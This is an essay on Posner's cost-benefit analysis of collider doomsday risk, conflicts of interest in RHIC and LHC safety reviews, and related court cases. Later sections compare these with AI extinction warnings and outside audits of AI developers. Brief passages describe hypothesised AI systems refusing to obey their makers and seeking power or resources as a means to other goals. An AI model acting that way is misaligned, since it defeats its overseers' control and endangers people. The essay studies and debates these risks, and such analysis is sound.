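*Anti-Prognostication* (Stone, 2005), a law review note on the book, gives Posner's calculation. Posner started with the ordinary costs and benefits. RHIC cost $600 million to build, and he expected it to run for ten years at $130 million a year. He discounted future sums at 3 percent a year, so that $103 next year counts as $100 today. At that rate, the running costs come to about $1.1 billion and the total cost to $1.7 billion. He put the benefits at $250 million a year, or $2.1 billion after discounting. Without any risk, RHIC was therefore worth $400 million more than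 it cost.

He then assumed, for the sake of argument, that RHIC had a one in 10 million chance each year of destroying the Earth. He valued a human life at $50,000 and counted 12 billion lives, twice the population at the time, as a crude allowance for future generations. Human extinction would then cost $600 trillion, so the expected cost of the risk was $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years after discounting. This turned the gain of $400 million into a loss of $100 million.

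### Why $50,000?

Economists usually work out the value of a life from what people demand for taking small risks. If 1,000 workers each want $7,000 to accept a one in 1,000 chance of death, together they receive $7 million for one expected death. Posner accepted $7 million as a typical American figure but thought it far too high for RHIC, because most people in the world are much poorer than Americans and because he believed people demand disproportionately little for accepting tiny risks. He compared this with Russian roulette, where the chance of death is one in six, about 167 times the workers' risk. Nearly everyone would demand far more than 167 times $7,000 to play. He reasoned that if people demand so much more per unit of risk when the risk is large, they should demand less per unit when it is very small.

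In *The Big One*, a long review of the book in an economics journal, Parson (2007) found this unconvincing. In the standard models, the price per unit of risk does climb steeply for large risks, but it is constant for risks below about one in 1,000. People do ignore many tiny risks, but they tend to overestimate the ones they dread or cannot control.

Posner's figures also produce an implausible result. For an asteroid strike that kills 1.5 billion people, he valued each life at $2 million, because that disaster is more likely than a strangelet disaster. The strike therefore costs $3 quadrillion, so by his figures killing a quarter of humanity is five times as bad as killing everyone.

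Posner called the low value conservative because it favours RHIC. According to Parson, a conventional value would make the cost of extinction 40 to 100 times as high.

### Changing the inputs

The table repeats Posner's calculation with other probabilities. The last column uses $2 million per life, which is 40 times his figure. All amounts are rounded.

| Chance of disaster per year | Cost of the risk over ten years | Net value of RHIC | Net value at $2 million a life |
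|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 million | $1 billion | −$600 million | −$41 billion |
| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | $500 million | −$100 million | −$20 billion |
| 1 in 500 million | $10 million | +$390 million | About zero |
| 1 in 10 billion | $500,000 | +$400 million | +$380 million |

If Posner's probability is a thousand times too high, as in the bottom row, the risk costs about as much as running RHIC for a day and a half, which is too little to affect the decision even at the higher value of life. Lowering his probability by a little more than a fifth would also reverse his result, because RHIC breaks even at about one in 13 million a year.

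The benefits are just as uncertain. Posner mentioned medical scanners, chip manufacturing and superconductors as products of earlier accelerator research, but Parson points out that Posner later suggested the true benefits of RHIC might be close to zero or even negative. If they are below about $200 million a year, RHIC would be a waste of money even if it carried no risk. Parson thought that some people would defend a figure of $1 billion a year, at which RHIC easily passes the cost-benefit test using Posner's probability of disaster.

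Posner concluded that RHIC ought to close, at least temporarily. His calculation does not support that, because it includes the $600 million construction cost, which closing the machine could not recover. Once the collider existed, its benefits of $250 million a year exceeded the $190 million in running costs and risk, so on his own figures it should have kept running. Even if the chance of catastrophe were one in 5 million a year, closing it would only have broken even. His numbers support a decision not to build RHIC, but they would justify closing it only if the benefits were lower or lives were worth more than he assumed.

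### Did he mistake a bound for an estimate?

Posner's figure of one in 10 million came from the safety reviews. Dar and colleagues put the upper bound for RHIC's planned ten years at one in 50 million, or one in 500 million a year. One of the bounds that the Brookhaven reviewers derived from the Moon's survival was one in 500,000 for the ten years, or one in 5 million a year. Hemel reports in *The End of the World As We Know It?*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, that Posner took a midpoint between the two teams' figures. The ordinary average of the two yearly bounds is almost exactly one in 10 million.

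The yearly and ten-year figures are easy to confuse. Hemel applies the one in 10 million to the whole decade, which would make the risk ten times smaller than in Posner's calculation. One in 5 million per year and one in 500,000 over ten years are the same bound, but Parson writes that the first came from an early draft and that the reviewers later changed it to the second. The reviewers' revision made their lunar bounds stronger.

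An average of two upper bounds is not an estimate of the risk. If both bounds are sound, the risk is below the smaller one, and RHIC passes Posner's test by $390 million. If only the Brookhaven bound is sound, the risk could be anywhere between zero and one in 5 million a year. Posner's average also leaves out the bound on which the reviewers mainly relied, the lunar bound of one in 500 billion a year. An ordinary average of two very different numbers is close to half the larger one. The midpoint in orders of magnitude would have been one in 50 million, which RHIC passes by $300 million.

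Posner knew that the figures were bounds and used his number only for the sake of argument, but he then drew a conclusion from it about a real machine. He seems to have been less careful in public. According to Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, he told an audience in Washington that Brookhaven's scientists had initially estimated a one in 500,000 chance of making strangelets. The reporter's objection, that later calculations had put the probability far lower, also treats the bounds as estimates. Even Parson, who suggested replacing the bounds with best guesses, later refers to the "probability estimates" for collider accidents.

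Posner's arithmetic works better as a version of Kent's test, which assumes the risk is as high as the bound allows. At that bound, one in 5 million a year, RHIC would not have been worth building. This is a fair criticism of anyone who offered the bound as sufficient reassurance.

Kapusta contrasted the one in 5 million figure with the odds in a lottery. If five million people each buy a ticket, someone will win. But RHIC might never destroy the Earth, however long it runs, because the laws of nature may not allow it. He read one in 5 million as the maximum likelihood that all three of these are true: stable strangelets exist, RHIC makes at least one, and that strangelet then grows out of control.

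This also affects what people should have learned from RHIC's first four years, which passed without a disaster. Posner thought they had learned nothing. He contrasted RHIC with an object that has a one in 1,000 chance of being a land mine. If you step on it and nothing happens, you have good reason to think it isn't one. He argued that four safe years at RHIC did not contradict a probability that was very low to begin with. Stone replied that the evidence should still lower the probability somewhat. The size of that reduction depends on what the probability describes. If each collision has the same tiny chance of causing a disaster, four safe years are to be expected, and the risk of the next year is unchanged. But if the doubt is whether RHIC readily makes dangerous strangelets, four safe years remove most of the risk, just as stepping safely on the object does.

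### Why scientists should not decide alone

Posner wrote that "social control of science cannot be left to the scientists". Brookhaven had picked the four reviewers itself, and he argued that they all had a stake in RHIC's success through their reputations, their careers and their own satisfaction. He also noted that they hoped the collider would produce a strangelet, although they dismissed the idea that one could be dangerous. They could hold both views because they thought any strangelet RHIC made would be positively charged or short-lived, but people who hope for a discovery are not the ideal judges of whether it is safe to look for it.

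He did not think the public or the courts were ready to take over. Ordinary people have no intuition for subatomic forces, and he wanted law schools to train more lawyers comfortable with scientific methods and vocabulary. Kapusta liked this idea but warned that law students with a scientific background nearly always go into patent law because it pays better.

Posner mainly proposed that Congress consider a law requiring a federal catastrophic-risks assessment board to review every project in certain fields, such as nanotechnology and experimental high-energy physics. The board would forbid any project that created an undue risk to human survival. He also cited a suggestion by the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero, similar to Kent's, that Brookhaven appoint a blue team to assess the danger objectively and a red team to make a "genuine effort at proving that the experiments are indeed dangerous".

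Posner was particularly concerned about RHIC-II, an upgrade that would raise the collision rate by a factor of up to 40 and that Brookhaven hoped to have running by 2010. He admitted that nobody knew its costs, benefits and risks well enough for an ordinary calculation. In such cases he recommended finding a range of spending that was neither grossly inadequate nor grossly excessive. On that basis he favoured postponing RHIC-II to allow more research on its safety, and he wanted neutral experts to compare its costs and benefits before anybody funded it. Years later, an opinion piece in the International Business Times still called for officials to consider the risk of strangelets, as well as the money, when deciding RHIC's funding.

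A permanent body would have interests of its own. Posner also proposed a centre for assessing catastrophic risks, but Peter (2005), in *Catastrophe*, a blog review of the book, pointed out that it would have a reason to exaggerate the risks to justify its existence. Posner was undecided about a special court for scientific disputes, which Peter expected to favour researchers. These biases are opposite, and Calogero's two teams have the advantage of making both sides' motives obvious.

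### The physicists' replies

Kapusta thought that Posner had misjudged the reviewers. The committee had two experimentalists who, as far as he knew, had never worked on the same experiment, and two theorists who had never written a paper together before the report. He added that physicists enjoy finding mistakes in each other's work, and concluded that a physicist would expect a fair report from such a group. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the four would protect one another, but it doesn't address Posner's complaint that all four wanted RHIC to run.

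But Kapusta called Posner's perspective legitimate. In court, each side argues its own case and attacks the other's, so a judge would naturally want a team arguing against the collider. Kapusta added that Dar and colleagues had found a loophole in the argument from the Moon. He knew of no professional physicist who was truly worried, and he thought the main lesson was that physicists should explain themselves better to the public. He ended his article by saying he did not believe the LHC would end the world, but acknowledged, "I cannot prove it".

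The Harvard physicists Hemel consulted were more dismissive. John Huth, who chaired the department, said the risk was "for all intents and purposes, zero". Gary Feldman said that weighing risks against benefits is useful only when there is a risk, and that this one was too close to zero for such weighing to help.

Feldman was right that the calculation cannot show how likely strangelets are. If physicists have good grounds for a probability far below Posner's, the result is the same as with no risk, as the table shows. But two of the reasons his colleagues gave were weaker than their confidence suggested. Masahiro Morii pointed out that the Tevatron had long produced more concentrated energy than RHIC, but the fear of strangelets was specific to collisions of heavy nuclei, which the Tevatron did not produce. Gerald Gabrielse cited the survival of the Moon, but Hemel noticed that Posner's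 book had already explained why that evidence might not apply to head-on collisions. The Brookhaven review's theoretical arguments were stronger.

### Parson's objection to the method

Parson agreed with Posner that all four dangers deserved more attention, but he thought cost-benefit analysis suited only some of them. It works reasonably well for asteroids because astronomers can estimate how often one strikes, and a government can decide how much to spend on telescopes to track them.

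For all four dangers, Posner used a shortcut he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided what society spends each year on preventing a disaster by what the disaster would cost. The result is the yearly probability at which that spending would equal the expected loss. If the real probability is much higher, he concluded, society should spend more. For example, the United States spent about $2 billion a year on defence against biological attacks, and he put the cost of the worst attack at $1 quadrillion, which gives a yearly probability of two in a million. He had no proper estimate of the real probability, but he was confident that it was higher.

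The shortcut leaves out whether spending would reduce the risk. Parson points out that if nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, and if a cheap measure removes it completely, there is no reason to spend more than that measure costs. For strangelets, the only obvious way to lower the risk is to close colliders or restrict research with them, which a larger safety budget would not do.

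Parson also objected that the inputs for RHIC are so uncertain that defensible figures can support either conclusion. He expected people to decide for other reasons and then choose figures to justify the decision. He thought the real disagreement was about how much a society should risk for the sake of knowledge, and that adding up what individuals would pay cannot settle it. Mises Daily, a libertarian site, made a similar complaint more rudely, calling the $600 trillion price of extinction an unintentional reductio ad absurdum of Posner's whole approach.

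The complaint about uncertain inputs is justified, since changing the probability by a fifth reverses the answer. The point about values is less convincing here, because postponing one machine while physicists look for better evidence does not commit a society to giving up exploration. Parson conceded that the choice might be easy if people could limit it to the one machine. He also credited Posner for asking what the public gets from an expensive collider and for insisting that the public has a right to decide.

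Economists have since found another problem with judging each catastrophe separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one is worth its cost on its own. This problem is greatest for expensive measures, such as rapidly changing the world's energy supply, and minor for RHIC, which was a small expense for a national government.

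### What the book says about superintelligent machines

Posner put AI in the same category as colliders, that of possible scientific accidents. He wrote that technology causes such risks and that "slowing down technology may therefore be the right response". *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, collects the main passages. Posner thought robots with human intelligence might arrive within decades, and he agreed with the inventor Ray Kurzweil that machines would then quickly overtake people. He warned that humans might become "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees", and that the robots might care as little about us as we do about other primates. They would not have to be conscious to be destructive, and they might turn on their makers unless people programmed them carefully.

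Posner also imagined machines becoming self-aware and refusing to obey a less intelligent species. MIRI contrasts this with the view of Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who don't expect machines to rebel. They argue that a powerful machine with almost any goal would have a reason to take all the resources it could, including those people need to live. Posner seems to have reached his conclusions without knowing their work.

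He also did not think that the possible benefits of technology outweighed the danger of extinction. In a passage from the book quoted on the web page *Richard Posner*, he discusses the hope that science will turn people into nearly immortal "near-gods". He calls this "a dubious plus" and says the benefit would certainly be smaller than the harm of extinction.

But Posner did not apply his calculation to AI. He gave no probability of disaster, no estimate of the benefits and no figure for what society was spending on prevention. Parson says Posner quickly set aside superintelligent machines and self-replicating nanomachines because they would need decades of scientific progress before they became a threat. Posner also thought the main obstacle to a computer with human abilities was software, not hardware. Peter was disappointed that AI got so little attention, and guessed that Posner saw it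 as an engineering problem that better laws were unlikely to solve.

The lack of a probability cannot be the whole explanation, because Posner had none for bioterrorism either and used his shortcut anyway. He could have done the same for AI. If extinction is valued at $600 trillion, spending $1 million a year on prevention is justified by a yearly risk of one in 600 million. By his test, anyone who thought the risk was higher would have had to support spending more. This holds even if the disaster is far off, since at his discount rate of 3 percent, one 50 years away still counts for nearly a quarter as much as one today. A better reason for waiting would have been that nobody in 2004 knew what to spend the money on, which is Parson's objection to the shortcut.

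## Who checked the reviewers?

Posner objected that Brookhaven had chosen the people who judged its machine. CERN went further with the LHC by choosing reviewers from its own staff. In 2007, with the collider nearly finished, CERN's managers set up the group that wrote the LSAG report, and CERN never presented that group as independent. All five members were physicists from CERN's Theory Division, according to *The Black Hole Case*, whose author, Eric Johnson, taught law at the University of North Dakota.

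### The authors and their ties

| Review | Who wrote it | Ties to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven review, 1999 | Four physicists chosen by Brookhaven's director | Some planned to do experiments at RHIC |
| Dar and colleagues, 1999 | Three theorists at CERN | CERN's next collider faced the same fear of strangelets |
| Blaizot and colleagues, 2003 | Six physicists, whom CERN called independent | One worked at CERN |
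| Giddings and Mangano, 2008 | One CERN physicist and one from California | CERN had already granted Giddings a visiting post |
| LSAG report, 2008 | Five CERN theorists | Mangano was one of them, and the report relied on his paper |

Johnson compared the 2008 reviews to a drug company bringing a product to market on the word of five employees, who relied on one employee and one scientist with a visiting post waiting for him. That would be "a scandal of epic proportions", he wrote. MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* suggested that this was perhaps his most powerful argument. Drug companies do run their own trials, but a regulator with its own scientists examines the results before the drug goes on sale, and colliders had no such regulator.

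CERN's Scientific Policy Committee came closest to checking the reviewers. It received both 2008 documents in May of that year, and CERN published them only after it approved them. The committee used stronger language than the documents did. It called the LSAG report "proof" of safety, and it called the astronomical data "irrefutable" where Giddings and Mangano had called them solid.

Some of the checking took place outside CERN. The peer-reviewed journal *Physical Review D* published Giddings and Mangano's paper. The particle physics division of the American Physical Society and Britain's Institute of Physics endorsed the LSAG report. CERN also arranged for Hermann Nicolai, of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics in Germany, to respond to Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist who had calculated that a black hole might destroy the Earth in a little over five years. Nicolai found Rössler's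 argument invalid and inconsistent.

The physicists had more at stake than their salaries. By 2008 CERN had little left besides its main programme, the LHC. Particle physicists also remembered that Congress had abandoned the Superconducting Supercollider in Texas during construction. At a conference on catastrophic risks that year, Mangano said that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place", and that only the physicists were fighting for it.

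### Could anyone else have done it?

The main defence of these arrangements is that few other people were competent to do the reviews. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes the other half as an extended network of their friends and acquaintances. John Ellis, who co-wrote the LSAG report, thought that Giddings and Mangano's paper might be too difficult even for well-educated physicists from other fields. Few members of a committee with no ties to colliders could have checked how a black hole loses its charge.

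This explains why a review needs insiders, but not why almost all the reviewers should be insiders. Kent, Plaga and Francesco Calogero, the Italian physicist who proposed the red and blue teams, understood the reports well enough to criticize them, and none worked for either laboratory. Kent's criticism led the Brookhaven reviewers to withdraw some of their claims. But nobody had asked the three to look for mistakes, and they published their objections only after the laboratories had announced that the machines were safe.

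In a 2000 paper about RHIC, Calogero also wrote that most of the people he had consulted, including friends, seemed more concerned with public relations than with presenting the facts objectively. He thanked several colleagues without naming them, apparently to avoid associating them with his views.

Defenders of the LHC also ask why physicists would endanger their own children. Johnson replied that nobody suspects them of wanting a disaster, but that people who stand to gain from an experiment might accept a higher risk than everyone else would. His reply is fair, but he supported it badly. He said the Brookhaven reviewers had called a one in 5,000 risk of destroying the Earth "comfortable". He took that figure from Kent's paper, where it was twice the correct value, and it was an upper bound, not the risk the reviewers believed they were taking.

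How CERN discussed the risk is better evidence of its incentives. Its chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had instructions to say that the probability of disaster was zero, not very small. When the astronomer Martin Rees put the risk at no more than one in 50 million, Ellis contacted him and obtained a statement that he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. Ellis told colleagues that Rees had "gone over to the not-talking-about-probability mode". CERN had reason to worry about giving a number, since people had mistaken the bounds for RHIC for estimates, but outsiders have no number to test if a laboratory won't state a bound.

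In 2010 Ellis told Physics World that the safety reviews were "a foregone conclusion" with no scientific motivation, though he accepted that people had a right to expect CERN to show that its arguments were valid. He explained that every new fear came back to the cosmic-ray argument. But the simple form of that argument fails for uncharged black holes, and Giddings and Mangano had needed months to replace it.

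### What the courts decided

Opponents of the LHC went to court in several countries. None of the rulings described here decided whether the collider was safe.

A Swiss court dismissed a case in 2008 because treaties protect CERN from legal action in Switzerland and France, its host countries. The treaties do require CERN to provide a way to settle private disputes, such as arbitration, but CERN controls the form. As far as Johnson could tell in 2009, no opponent had tried this option.

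In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho got around this immunity by suing the United States Department of Energy, which had helped pay for the LHC. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions in advance. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that the government's part in the project was too small to give her court jurisdiction. She wrote that the complaint reflected "disagreement among scientists" and that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but suggested that the debate belonged in politics. Even if Wagner and Sancho had won, the law would only have required a pause while the government wrote an environmental impact statement.

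The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2010 for a different reason, lack of standing. To have standing in an American federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court could remedy. The judges held that a speculative fear of future harm does not qualify. They added that the United States was only an observer at CERN and did not control it, so the lack of an impact statement could not cause the Earth's destruction. Calling the fear speculative came closer to judging the physics than anything Gillmor wrote, but the judges did not weigh the safety reports.

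In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights received a request for interim measures, or emergency orders, to stop the LHC from starting. It refused in a short email that gave no reasons, so the refusal doesn't show what the judges thought of the danger.

The German court came closest to examining the science. A citizen wanted her government to use its membership of CERN to prevent the collider from running at full power, and argued that the constitution obliged the state to protect her life. On February 18, 2010, the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up her complaint. The judges held that a complainant must explain coherently how the harm could happen and address the scientific counterarguments in adequate technical detail. They said it was not enough to express a general distrust of the laws of physics or to claim that nobody can rule out a disaster with complete certainty. These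 requirements applied however large the feared disaster, the judges reasoned, because otherwise people could block any research by predicting a terrible enough outcome.

A month earlier, MIT Technology Review had written that the lawsuits failed over jurisdiction, not safety. That was a fair summary of the earlier cases, but the German court ruled on the quality of the complaint and did not need to decide whether it had jurisdiction over CERN. The court still did not find that the LHC was safe, because a correct warning can be poorly argued.

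### Why a judge's usual methods fail

Johnson thought that courts should decide such cases, and that American courts already had the power to stop a dangerous activity before anyone was hurt. His main precedent was a 1946 Kentucky case in which a railway tried to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine. The trial judge refused, because a landslide would kill people only if it happened to hit a passing train. The appeals court reversed this, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds", although that rule, taken literally, would forbid anything that carries a risk of death, including running trains.

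A plaintiff who cannot wait for a trial can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop an activity until the trial is over. Under one common test, the plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and show that letting the activity continue would do far more harm than stopping it. The loss of the Earth easily outweighs any delay to an experiment, so the decision would depend on whether the questions are serious. The hearing can take place as soon as ten days after the defendant receives notice, which is not long enough for a judge to learn the physics.

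Judges normally turn to expert witnesses. In its *Daubert* decision, the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether an expert's theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field generally accepts it. Johnson found these criteria of little help. Only the destruction of the Earth would confirm the critics' theory, and years of safe running would not prove that the machine was safe. If online discussion counts as review, other scientists had reviewed the arguments on both sides. General acceptance clearly favoured CERN, but the critics' complaint was that particle physicists as a group had misjudged the risk of their own experiment.

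Cost-benefit analysis did no better. If losing the Earth counts as an infinite loss, the expected loss is zero when the risk is zero but infinite when the risk is one in a trillion. Giddings and Mangano's phrase "no risk of any significance whatsoever" could describe either risk.

### Judging the process instead

Johnson therefore proposed that judges examine how the scientists reached their conclusion, looking for unreliable theory, mistakes in the work, group pressure and self-interest.

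A court judging the theory would ask how new it is and how often it has changed. Johnson traced three versions, over nine years, of the argument that colliders wouldn't make dangerous black holes. The first was that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, the second that any black hole would evaporate through Hawking radiation, and the third that white dwarfs have survived cosmic-ray collisions. In 2004, a year after CERN had relied on Hawking radiation, William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory behind it, questioned how well physicists had derived the effect. Johnson exaggerates when he says that CERN then abandoned the argument, and Unruh wrote in 2007 that the effect was "almost certainly right". But a judge could still reasonably ask how long the white dwarf argument would last.

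To check for mistakes in the work, a judge can look at how many assumptions an argument makes and where its data come from. The data on five of the eight white dwarfs, for example, depended on a single 2007 paper by astronomers who did not know that anyone would use their measurements to judge a collider's safety. Experts also overlooked something simple while building the LHC. One of its magnet units broke apart during a test in 2007, and the director of Fermilab, which had built the magnet, said that his staff and four engineering reviews had missed "some very simple balance of forces". This was an engineering error, not an error in the safety argument, but it shows that several reviews do not help much if they all share a blind spot.

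To look for group pressure, Johnson used the psychologist Irving Janis's theory of "groupthink", which describes how close-knit groups talk themselves into bad decisions. Janis thought the danger was greatest when a group is cohesive, has leaders who already prefer one answer and is cut off from outsiders. Johnson saw all three conditions at CERN. Ellis had called the LHC's critics "nuts" and hinted that Wagner was suing for money, although Wagner had asked only for an order to stop the machine. Physicists know that expectations can distort their results. In one search for free quarks, the measurements matched the predicted charges very well. The match disappeared when the researchers hid the true values from themselves during the analysis.

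A court could investigate all this by ordering the laboratory to hand over documents and questioning witnesses under oath. In his 2017 chapter, Johnson added another test, comparing what scientists say about their own experiment with what they say about other risks. The physicist Lisa Randall called the chance of dangerous black holes at the LHC "essentially nonexistent" and was content to rely on experts. In the same book, she blamed the 2008 financial crisis partly on experts who had ignored unlikely events and had conflicts of interest. She admitted that she did not quite know how to reconcile the two positions.

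*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) examines experiments that the American government runs itself, such as RHIC. Nobody can sue a federal agency unless Congress has allowed it. The law that lets people sue for negligence provides only for compensation after the harm is done, and it exempts decisions that Congress left to an agency's judgement. The law on administrative procedure has detailed rules for agencies that regulate others, but almost none for agencies' own experiments. So the Department of Energy decided for itself whether RHIC was safe enough. According to Johnson, by 2016 it had upgraded the machine without a new safety assessment. Johnson wanted judges to review such decisions without deferring to the agency.

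### Objections to the proposal

A scientist's obvious reply is, "If I've made a mistake, point it out." Johnson accepted this as fair among physicists but not in court, where the question is whether to expose other people to a risk. Ord and colleagues' formula supports him, since an argument can be flawed even if nobody has found the flaw. But the formula also requires the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. A study of groupthink at CERN might show that the reviewers were unreliable, but it can't supply that probability because it wouldn't show whether black holes are dangerous.

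The German judges would probably have rejected a case built on Johnson's method alone, because it offers reasons to distrust the scientists without explaining how the disaster would happen. Their rule protects research from invented fears, but it is hardest for complainants to meet when the subject is most difficult and nearly all the experts work for the other side.

The signs that Johnson looks for are also ambiguous. He treats the changing arguments as evidence that the theory was unstable, but physicists themselves found and published the weaknesses. Giddings helped show that the LHC might make black holes before he helped show that they would be harmless. If CERN had kept its 2003 argument unchanged, a critic could have called that dogmatic. Nearly every large project employs most of the people who understand it, so a judge who looks for self-interest will find some. Johnson recognized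 that frivolous objectors could use the courts to halt any science too complicated for outsiders to follow. He did not say how much bias should be enough to stop a machine, and he took no position on whether a court should stop the LHC.

Judges also seem unlikely to get the human facts right. Johnson guessed that he understood the physics about as well as a typical judge would, and he had far more time to study it. Yet he wrote that three of the four Brookhaven reviewers were experimenters who planned to work at RHIC, when two of the four were theorists. He accused CERN's committee of wrongly citing the Sun as evidence, although Giddings and Mangano had used the Sun in their argument about charged black holes. In 2017 he presented a figure of less than 10<sup>-40</sup> from a talk by Mangano as the probability of a disaster, though his own footnote correctly gives it as the chance that a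 certain white dwarf would have survived if such black holes were dangerous. In a trial, CERN's lawyers would have corrected these errors, which supports Johnson's view that a court can learn more than a lone author.

Evidence of bias is therefore a better reason to order a second review, by people without ties to the laboratory, than to shut down a machine. A second review costs little compared with a collider, and it lets the new reviewers test the safety argument.

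### Outside review of AI developers

In September 2026, several AI companies agreed to some outside review. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that evaluators from other organizations work inside AI companies. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this and that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Illinois has an audit law, which companies cannot abandon as they could a promise.

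These evaluators will depend on the companies more than the collider critics depended on the laboratories. Kent found the mistakes in the RHIC reports by reading them, and Plaga could challenge Giddings and Mangano using published physics. But outsiders can examine an AI company's unreleased models, and its records of how they behave, only if the company allows it. It therefore matters a great deal who chooses and pays the evaluators, and whether they can publish their findings without the company's permission.

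## Does the collider record justify dismissing warnings about AI?

Alarm about AI spread in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI systems with what people want, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. These warnings may sound familiar to people who remember the collider scares.

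Few writers seem to compare fears about colliders with fears about AI, and most who do aren't trying to dismiss the danger from AI. Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, calls the objection to the LHC "almost laughable" but thinks it raises a real question, for AI as well, about how likely an activity must be to destroy humanity before the risk outweighs the benefits. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* discusses AI alongside RHIC, the first atomic bomb, genetic engineering and radio messages to aliens. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* opens with Fermi's bets before the Trinity test.

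Sceptics of AI risk usually choose comparisons other than particle colliders. The AI researcher François Chollet likened people who fear AI to a doomsday cult, The Decoder reported. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects more to how the AI industry has framed the debate than to the probabilities. The collider record is not among the three sceptical arguments that Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider most popular and analyse in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One of the three is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and the others concern human frailty and the chances people would have to intervene.

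No prominent sceptic appears to have argued that AI warnings are wrong because the collider warnings were, so the argument examined here is a reconstruction. Frank Wilczek, one of the Brookhaven reviewers, didn't draw that conclusion. In 2014 he co-wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in The Independent with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history".

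A sceptic could still draw any of three conclusions from the colliders:

- Doomsday warnings have a record of failure, so this one will probably fail too.
- People may ignore a catastrophe until somebody demonstrates how it would happen.
- People may set a catastrophe aside once an examination has excluded it.

### The record of failed warnings

Scientific American's *Revisiting Doomsday at the LHC* mentions that accelerators at Fermilab and at SLAC, a laboratory in California, caused alarm before RHIC did. Project Syndicate's *Apocalypse Not Now* groups the collider fears with the supposed Mayan prophecy for 2012 and the Y2K computer bug, which cost the United States an estimated $300 billion. That article does not mention AI, but Mueller (2026) uses the same argument against AI warnings in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. His examples are mostly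 about war. After the First World War, prominent people predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilization, and in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that nothing could prevent a nuclear war.

All these predictions failed. Anyone who hears a new prophecy and knows nothing else about it should expect it to fail as well.

But people usually do know something else, and the record looks different depending on which warnings they count. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) uses the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 as its example. Engineers had foreseen that cold could make the seals on the booster rockets fail, and they argued for hours against launching. Their managers overruled them, and the seven astronauts died. That warning came from engineers who had designed the system, whereas most of the collider warnings came from outsiders,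 and the people who knew the machines best rejected them. AI fits neither pattern neatly, because its own experts disagree. Price and Connelly also concede that their link to a future AI is less direct than the engineers' link to the shuttle.

Some warnings also look false afterwards because people acted on them. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, so the quiet New Year does not show that the bug was harmless. Mueller himself quotes with approval a newspaper's view that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". If such restraint prevented some past disasters, that is a reason to heed a warning.

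Genetic engineering is a more awkward case for both sides, because the alarm was false but the people who raised it could defend how they had handled it. In 1974 a committee of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments combining DNA from different organisms, and the whole field complied. A conference the next year let most of the work resume under strict rules, which regulators later relaxed. Berg said in 2007 that the biologists had overestimated the risks, but that caution had been sensible because they had no data.

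A record of extinction warnings cannot include one that came true, because nobody would be left to record it. Warnings about smaller disasters don't have this problem, and some of them did come true, such as the one engineers gave before the *Challenger* launch.

Even without this defect, the most relevant part of the record is very short. The forum post *n=3 AI Risk Quick Math and Reasoning* counts between two and six major experiments, including Trinity and the LHC, that seemed to have some small chance of destroying all life. Suppose there were six, each with the same unknown chance of disaster. By the usual 95 percent standard, six safe results rule out only a chance above 39 percent per experiment, because at 39 percent all six would still end safely one time in 20. With two experiments, the limit is 78 percent. Physicists had far better reasons than this record for believing that the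 LHC was safe. The post puts the chance of an accident of this kind with AI at 1 percent but the total risk at 23 percent, mostly because an AI might seek power as a means to its other goals.

Mueller fairly complains that if humanity is still here in ten years, people who predicted a 10 percent chance of extinction can claim to have been 90 percent right. Survival would hardly test their prediction. Someone who put the risk at 10 percent gave survival a 90 percent chance, and someone who put it at one in 1,000 gave survival a 99.9 percent chance. Ten safe years would favour the second person by only about 1.1 to 1, which also means that safe years cannot do much to vindicate the sceptic.

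### Does a warning need a demonstrated mechanism?

Michael Vermeer studies the security risks of new technologies at RAND, a policy research organization. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), he calls predictions of extinction by AI "prophecies" because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how extinction would happen. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds an objection from Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, that most AI insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine the disaster starting. A programmer who expects an AI to design a fatal plague, for instance, may know little virology. Marcus nevertheless found Coxon's warning plausible, though he thought it exaggerated the timing.

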